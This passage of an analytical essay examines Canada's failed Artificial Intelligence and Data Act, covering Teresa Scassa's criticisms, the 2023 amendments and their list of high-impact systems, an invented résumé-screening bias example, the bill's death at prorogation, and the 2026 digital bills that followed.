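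The genetic discrimination case also suggests that Parliament had the power to go beyond AIDA's regulatory duties. It might have used criminal law to prohibit certain uses of AI even within one province, although the close vote in that case shows that doing so would have been legally risky. Constitutional limits do not fully explain why the bill contained no bans, and they have little to do with its definition of harm.

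The Act also exempted federal departments, although the constitution did not require it to. Scassa traces that exclusion to a Canadian habit of writing separate rules for the public and private sectors. The EU's data protection law covers both sectors, with some adjustments for public bodies, and so does its AI Act. Quebec kept separate privacy statutes but reformed them together in 2021, which made it easier to coordinate their definitions. The federal government left its own AI systems to the Directive, which the Treasury Board Secretariat oversees.

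The defence and intelligence exclusion named two security agencies, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service and the Communications Security Establishment, which handles electronic intelligence. Because it applied to products and services under official control, it could have released private suppliers from duties as well as the agencies themselves. Law360's *Civil liberties groups express fundamental rights concerns over proposed AI legislation* reports that these groups criticised the exclusion of tools that companies build solely for national security bodies.

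Scassa saw no clear reason to exempt non-military uses of AI, such as the recruitment tool that the Department of National Defence contracted for in 2020. The EU proposal exempted only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes".

Her claim that the exclusion would "preclude AI governance" for systems like this one is too strong. According to the newspaper headline in her own footnote, the department had "skirted federal rules" in using AI, so other rules evidently existed. But the example still helps her case against the exclusion, because if a department can sidestep internal rules, there is reason to back them with a statute.

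### Overlaps with other regulators

AIDA would have overlapped with the work of existing regulators. For example, one AI system could have led to both a discrimination complaint at the Canadian Human Rights Commission and an order from the Minister. As Scassa describes the intended division, AIDA was meant to prevent discrimination, while human rights law would deal with complaints. This is workable in principle, but the Commission, which has experience with discrimination, would have had no direct role in preventing it.

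The boundary between AIDA and privacy law was less clear. The new privacy statute left anonymized data to AIDA. It defined "anonymized" strictly, but AIDA did not define the term. Suppose the Toronto company trained its software on old résumés after removing the names. If someone could still identify the applicants from their job histories, the Privacy Commissioner might treat the résumés as personal information, while the company might call them anonymized and argue that AIDA applied. Which regulator was in charge would then depend on a technical dispute about the data. A Quebec company trading across borders would also have faced Quebec's anonymization rules.

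Scassa thought the government might resolve some overlaps when it defined "high-impact system". The companion document suggested the same, since its criteria included whether another law adequately regulated the risks. That approach could reduce duplication, but it could also exclude a system from AIDA because of a law that only helps people after they have been harmed.

### A worked example: the résumé-screening tool

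The following case and its numbers are invented. The Toronto company sells its software to employers in several provinces. One employer, a retailer with stores across the country, receives applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women with similar qualifications. The software passes 300 of the men and 180 of the women to a human recruiter. It marks applicants down for gaps in employment, and more of the women than the men have gaps from parental leave.

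Without regulations, AIDA would have required nothing specific here. If the cabinet had classed hiring tools as high-impact and brought the rest of the scheme into force, the company would have needed measures to identify and reduce the risk of biased output. A sensible test would have revealed the difference in pass rates, but the Act itself neither required that test nor set a maximum difference.

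The company might then have argued that the difference was justified because continuous experience predicts performance. The companion document discussed a similar problem in lending, where income often correlates with race and gender but is relevant to credit. A lender may use income as long as the system does not amplify the correlation or use income as a proxy for a protected trait. AIDA did not define "justification", so the Minister or a court would have had to decide whether penalising parental leave was justified.

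Responsibility would also have depended on who caused the problem. In a hypothetical case in the companion document, Firm A, which develops and sells a system, has to test it and document its limits, while Firm B, which operates it, has to use it appropriately and monitor it. If the retailer had raised the penalty for employment gaps against the Toronto company's instructions, the retailer could have been at fault. If the company had sold the software with that penalty and no warning, the company would have struggled to shift the blame.

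The public description would have had to cover the software's purpose and the measures against bias, but not necessarily the pass rates, so a rejected woman could have read it without learning that the software favoured men.

The duty to notify the Minister would have been harder to apply. If women had passed at the men's rate, 120 more would have reached the recruiter. That shows a loss to women as a group, but nobody could say which individuals would have advanced or been hired. Unless the regulations had defined material harm to include such a case, the company could have argued that it had nothing to report. Without a report or a complaint process, the Minister might not have known to ask for the company's records.

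### Would other laws have helped?

The best reply to Scassa is that AIDA did not have to address every harm. The rejected woman could have brought a human rights complaint against the retailer, probably under provincial law. ISED's companion document lists other statutes that already applied to AI, including the Criminal Code and laws on consumer products, medicines, vehicles and banking. A federal act aimed at prevention could leave compensation to these laws, and Parliament could not have taken over the provinces' part of the work.

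Scassa acknowledges that remedies may exist in tort, contract and privacy law, and her article notes that human rights and privacy proceedings can lead to compensation. But she cautions that nobody yet knows how well these older remedies will work for AI. She also acknowledges that a federal government lacks the authority of a unitary state, which is partly why she recommends working with the provinces on common standards.

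The government itself said that people may never learn of AI bias, which is a reason to share Scassa's reservation. A woman who knows that the software treated her unfairly can get compensation under existing laws, but in the invented case only the company and perhaps the retailer have the figures she would need to find out. AIDA would have encouraged the company to collect those figures but would not have required it to show them to her.

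## Did the 2023 amendments answer her objections, and what followed?

In November 2023, seventeen months after introducing AIDA, the government proposed to rewrite much of it. The new text listed the kinds of AI system the Act would cover, which answered one of Scassa's main objections. It gave the AI and Data Commissioner more powers but left the power to issue orders with the Minister. The changes also came too late to provide the consultation she had wanted before the bill existed. The House never voted on them.

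### Two months without a text

The Minister told the industry committee on 26 September 2023 that he would amend the bill, but he did not supply the wording. According to Michael Geist's testimony in the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2023), the government at first planned to withhold the wording until clause-by-clause review, when members vote on changes. Brad Vis, a Conservative member, said at the same hearing that the committee had needed a motion to get a copy. A letter describing the changes arrived in early October. The Minister later gave its date as 3 October, while Norton Rose Fulbright (2023) gives 5 October. The text on AI followed on 28 November.

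Scassa appeared before the committee during this gap, on 26 October. She said she had "very substantial concerns" about AIDA and offered to take questions on it, but she spent her five minutes on the privacy statute, and members also asked mainly about privacy. Later in the hearing she called AIDA "very seriously problematic" without elaborating.

Two of her points about privacy resemble her case against AIDA. She wanted the statute, rather than regulations, to set the limits on collecting personal data from public websites. She also opposed a new tribunal that could overturn the Privacy Commissioner's findings, partly because it might disrupt the joint work of federal and provincial commissioners.

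Four days later, Hemmadi quoted her in The Logic, a business news outlet, which identified her as a member of the federal AI advisory council. She said the planned changes would leave AIDA's overall structure and approach "baked into the legislation". She added that there was "no prize" for regulating first, and proposed a "broad national conversation" on AI governance instead.

She was commenting on an outline, but her comment still applied to the full text, which followed the outline. In December she discussed the finished amendments on a call with Michael Fekete and Sam Ip, partners at the law firm Osler. Osler's *Key features and implications of ISED's sweeping amendments* lists the subjects they covered, including how the new requirements compared with those abroad, but does not give her opinion of the amendments.

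### What the new text contained

Ferguson, Whiteside and Savoie (2023), in a bulletin for the law firm Fasken, describe seven classes of high-impact system that the amendments would have put in the statute.

| Class | What it covered | The government's concern |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Recruitment, hiring, promotion and dismissal | Old biases in who sees a job advertisement and how applicants rank |
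| Services | Whether a person gets a service, of what type, at what cost and how soon | Historical bias |
| Biometrics | Identifying people from bodily data, or assessing their behaviour or state of mind | Bias and psychological harm on a large scale |
| Online content | Moderating and ranking content on platforms such as search engines and social media | Freedom of expression, for example if a system misreads a dialect |
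| Health care and emergency services | Uses in these fields, apart from certain medical devices that another law regulates | Discrimination, health and safety |
| Courts and administrative bodies | Decisions about individuals in legal or administrative proceedings | Bias that affects rights and access to justice |
| Law enforcement | Use by police and other peace officers | Discrimination, safety and effectiveness |

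The cabinet could have added classes later, but only after considering how severe and extensive the possible harm was, including harm to human rights and "social harms", and whether another law already regulated the systems adequately.

The amendments also divided the duties among four groups: firms that train machine learning models for high-impact uses, firms that build high-impact systems, firms that supply those systems, and organisations that run them. Developers would have had to deal with risks they could control during design, while an organisation running a system would have had to collect feedback on its performance and report incidents. A firm that substantially modified someone else's system would have taken on duties of its own. The duties would have begun only when a system reached the market or went into use, so research and development would have been exempt.

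The amendments proposed separate rules for general-purpose systems, which are designed for many uses, including some their developers have not foreseen. Before putting one on the market, a developer would have had to assess its possible harms, reduce the risks, test whether the measures worked and make human oversight possible. The developer would also have had to keep records, report serious incidents and publish a plain-language description. The Minister was mainly worried about deepfakes, and developers of systems that generate text, images or sound would have had to make their best efforts to ensure that people could detect that the output was artificial.

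Organisations responsible for high-impact or general-purpose systems would also have needed a written "accountability framework" setting out who was responsible for what, how the organisation managed risk and data, and what training its staff received.

### Which objections the new text met

The 2023 amendments largely answered Scassa's complaint that AIDA did not define its own scope, since a company could now have found its product in the statute, as it could in the EU's AI Act. People still disagreed about whether the classes were the right ones. Sookman (2023), in *Government proposals to amend AIDA*, called the list in the October letter "vague and open ended" and objected that the government still would not say how much risk made a system high-impact. For example, the class for services covered decisions about cost, so on its face it could have included both a bank's mortgage model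 and a cinema's personalised discounts.

Geist found it puzzling that the list treated search and social media algorithms like police or medical systems, and he knew of no other country that did so. Brenda McPhail thought the list left too much out. She pointed the committee to the Toronto Police Service, which had sorted AI into risk tiers after a public consultation. Low-risk tools still needed an assessment, riskier ones needed more safeguards, and the police banned some entirely. The amendments kept a single cut-off instead. Sookman's and McPhail's objections are partly compatible, because a tiered law could cover more systems while imposing fewer requirements on the harmless ones.

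The amendments partly answered Scassa's objection that the Act left too much to regulations. Parliament would have voted on the first seven classes and on separate duties for each group, and the cabinet would have had some guidance when adding to the list. But regulations would still have filled in the accountability frameworks, and the guidance was unclear. As Ferguson and colleagues observe, the government admitted that other laws already covered its first seven classes to some degree, so it is hard to see when overlap with other laws would have kept a new class off the list.

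The Commissioner gained the most from the amendments. The statute itself would have given the office power to demand a company's risk assessments and accountability framework and to share information with eight other regulators and departments. The Commissioner could also have audited a company, entering its premises and testing its systems, if there were reasonable grounds to believe that it had broken the law or was likely to. This partly answered Scassa's complaint that oversight was reactive, since the 2022 text allowed audits only after a suspected breach.

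But only the Minister could have issued orders. A Commissioner who found that a product discriminated could have recommended a correction, but would then have had to persuade the Minister to impose it. A senior official repeated the government's case for keeping the office inside ISED and told Hemmadi that the commissioners of competition and patents also had ties to the department. The comparison with competition law is only partly reassuring, because the Competition Commissioner takes contested cases to a separate tribunal rather than to the Minister. OpenMedia, a digital rights group, responded to the amendments with its *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package*, which still listed the lack of an independent Commissioner among the concerns of the Assembly of First Nations.

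The amendments did less to answer her objection about individual harm. Ferguson and colleagues list new definitions of an AI system, a machine learning model and a general-purpose system, but no new definition of harm. The cabinet would have considered "social harms" when deciding whether to add a class of systems to the list, so the government had accepted that such harm exists. But a company assessing a system already on the list would still have looked for harm to individuals and biased output.

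The amendments narrowed the public-sector gap but did not close it. Two of the seven classes covered courts and policing, so companies selling to those bodies would have known that their products were high-impact. The exclusion of national defence and the two security agencies remained, and OpenMedia reports that the Assembly of First Nations called it "chilling". The group also asked for bans on "unacceptable risk" uses such as facial recognition in public places, but the amendments did not include them.

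The one objection that no amendment could have met was about consultation. Scassa complained that nobody had asked the public what kind of law it wanted. By September 2023, ISED officials had held more than 300 meetings on Bill C-27 with business leaders, academics and civil society, a figure that Ryan Turnbull, a Liberal member, cited to the witnesses in October. Those meetings could improve the bill's details, but they took place after the government had introduced it. The amendments arguably made the problem worse. Sookman (2023), in *Analyzing AIDA 2.0*, wrote that they would impose many requirements "never even hinted at" when the government introduced AIDA.

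The amended Act would have removed the main uncertainty for the Toronto company with the résumé-screening software, because hiring tools were in the first class. The company would have had to test its anti-bias measures, and the Commissioner could have asked to see the assessment. But the woman the software rejected would still have had no clear way to obtain the figures or complain under AIDA.

### The case for acting quickly

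In a letter of 28 November, the Minister argued that "the cost of delay to Canadians would be significant" and that without AIDA, AI systems would go "unregulated in Canada for many more years". Ferguson and colleagues took this to imply that existing human rights and privacy laws could not deal with risks such as bias. That implication overstates the gap, since those laws already applied to AI, but the Minister was right that none of them required companies across the economy to test AI systems before selling them.

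Geist advised the committee to go slowly. He had first testified in 1999 on the bill that became PIPEDA, and the choices made in it were still in force 24 years later. He said members should assume that whatever they passed would still be the law in 2035 or even 2040, and he suggested shelving the AI part or studying it separately. McPhail went further and wanted a "reset" of AIDA, although her written brief also proposed specific amendments in case the bill went ahead.

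Scassa's position was close to McPhail's. A later witness, quoted by openparliament.ca, cited Scassa's research on agility to argue that AIDA lacked "substance and credibility", and recommended separating it from Bill C-27 and starting a proper consultation.

The disagreement was about how easily Parliament could repair a flawed law. If it could amend AIDA every few years, it made sense to pass an imperfect version first. PIPEDA's history supports the critics. According to Geist, the law required a review every five years, but the first review took years to produce any changes and no effective review followed. But the government was right about the downside of waiting, since three years after the Minister's letter, Canada still has no general AI statute.

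### Why the bill died

The immediate cause of the bill's end was prorogation, which closes a parliamentary session and leaves any bill that has not become law "entirely terminated", as Fasken explains in *Prorogation's Digital Impact* (2025). Attard-Frost (2025), in *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*, places the bill's end in "a historic bout of political turbulence". The next session was not due to begin until 24 March 2025, and an election was required by late October. In *Canadian privacy and AI horizon shifts again* (2025), DLA Piper therefore doubted that Parliament would pass any new law before the vote, even if it revived the bill.

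Politics explains why the bill died in January 2025, but not why it was still in committee, where it had been since April 2023. Some of the delay followed from decisions that critics had questioned at the time. Geist had warned that combining AI and privacy in one bill made it hard to study either properly, and the committee then lost time waiting for amendments. *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, a later academic study, criticises the federal department's "dual agendas of regulating and promoting AI" and calls for meaningful public participation in future policy. Its criticism is close to Scassa's, but it does not prove that a bill with an independent regulator would have passed. Industry might have resisted such a bill more strongly.

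In *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It*, Stevenson and da Mota instead ask whether a general AI law was the right approach for Canada. They write that AIDA died without producing "a single enforceable rule", and they favour coordinating the rules that already exist. The national coordinating body that Scassa proposed to the committee after AIDA's failure would serve a similar purpose.

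### Canadian AI law after AIDA

The government that took office in 2025 did not bring AIDA back. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, warned that Canada may have "over-indexed" on AI regulation (Geist, 2025). The national AI strategy of June 2026 relies on targeted legislation, including privacy reform, instead of a separate AI statute, according to DLA Piper (2026).

For now, AI in Canada falls under what Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) calls a "patchwork" of amended statutes, common law, regulatory guidance and court decisions. Some of these rules are provincial, such as Ontario's employment laws, which may require employers to disclose in a public job posting that they use AI. This could tell an applicant that software had screened her, but not how it treated women. Ontario also has a directive on the use of AI by its ministries and provincial agencies, and regulations could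 extend rules to other public bodies, according to IAPP's *We cannot be left behind*.

Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* that the federal government released its strategy and introduced two digital bills within two weeks in June 2026. Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would bar children under 16 from social media, set safety duties for platforms and AI chatbots, and create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce them. Bill C-36, which followed within a week, would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules and have the same commission enforce the new ones, renaming it the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada.

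Bill C-36 regulates AI only where it involves personal information. Gowling WLG notes that the bill contains no separate AI statute but does have provisions on automated decisions. According to National Magazine's *Is the feds’ digital privacy bill enlightened or uncertain?*, people could ask a human decision-maker to explain how an automated decision about them was made, and the definition of personal information would include inferences. The highest penalties, the greater of $25 million and 5% of global revenue, match AIDA's fines for its most serious offences. These measures do not replace AIDA's duty to look for bias before harm occurs.

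The bill may also make more data available for AI. It would let companies use, and now also disclose, personal information without consent where they have a "legitimate interest" that outweighs foreseeable harm to the person. Scassa told National Magazine that adding disclosure was "a game-changer", because a company could pass someone's information to a business the person had never dealt with. Companies would have to assess the privacy risks and outline how they rely on the exception, but she noted they would not have to describe specific transfers.

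### A less independent privacy regulator

Scassa's strongest criticism of Bill C-36 concerns the regulator. In 2023 she objected that AIDA would create a Commissioner without independence. Bill C-36 would take responsibility for private-sector privacy away from a commissioner who is already independent. She expects a loss of independence, credibility, experience and professional networks, and calls the new body a "weird structure" of five commissioners who need no particular privacy experience. In the title of her post on the bill, listed among the sources for OpenMedia's *Fix Bill C-36*, she asks whether it is "renovation or demolition".

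One member of the commission would oversee privacy investigations, while a separate part would decide cases. Scassa traces this design to a concern that a regulator that can issue orders should separate policy from adjudication. She objects that renewable five-year terms would weaken the commissioners' security in office. The cabinet would appoint them, so a commissioner hoping for another term would have reason not to displease the government. By contrast, both chambers of Parliament must approve the Privacy Commissioner's appointment.

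OpenMedia also objects to section 77 of the bill, which would make the commission consider trade agreements, economic growth, competition and innovation before it investigates or enforces. The group concludes that the commission will face pressure to overlook violations. That conclusion goes beyond the section's wording, since a regulator can consider economic growth and still act. But the section would give companies an argument against almost any investigation.

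It is less clear which minister the commission would answer to. OpenMedia names Solomon, who also leads the strategy to promote AI, while Scassa thought it would probably be the minister of industry. Either arrangement would raise the concern she had about AIDA, that one minister would both promote an industry and have influence over its regulator. She thinks the bill treats data mainly as a matter of economic policy, with privacy as one part of it, and calls this "a complete shift".

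Chantal Bernier, a former interim Privacy Commissioner now at the law firm Dentons, supports the new structure. She argues that privacy and online safety overlap, for example when someone uses a person's data to make a deepfake, and that the broadcasting regulator and the Competition Bureau work well without answering directly to Parliament. Her second argument resembles the official's defence of AIDA's Commissioner in 2023. It is stronger here because commissioners with fixed terms would be more independent of the government than a civil servant inside ISED, but it still would not explain why privacy needs a less independent regulator than it has now. CIPPIC calls the change "troubling". David Fraser of the law firm McInnes Cooper would give the new powers to the Privacy Commissioner and let the commission hear appeals.

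In September 2026, Solomon stood by the plan and promised a regulator "with teeth" (Nichols, 2026, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*). Parliament was still debating the digital bills in late October. Even if Bill C-36 passes, Geist expects its built-in steps to delay any substantive privacy reform until 2030 or later, partly because the government would first have to set up the new commission.
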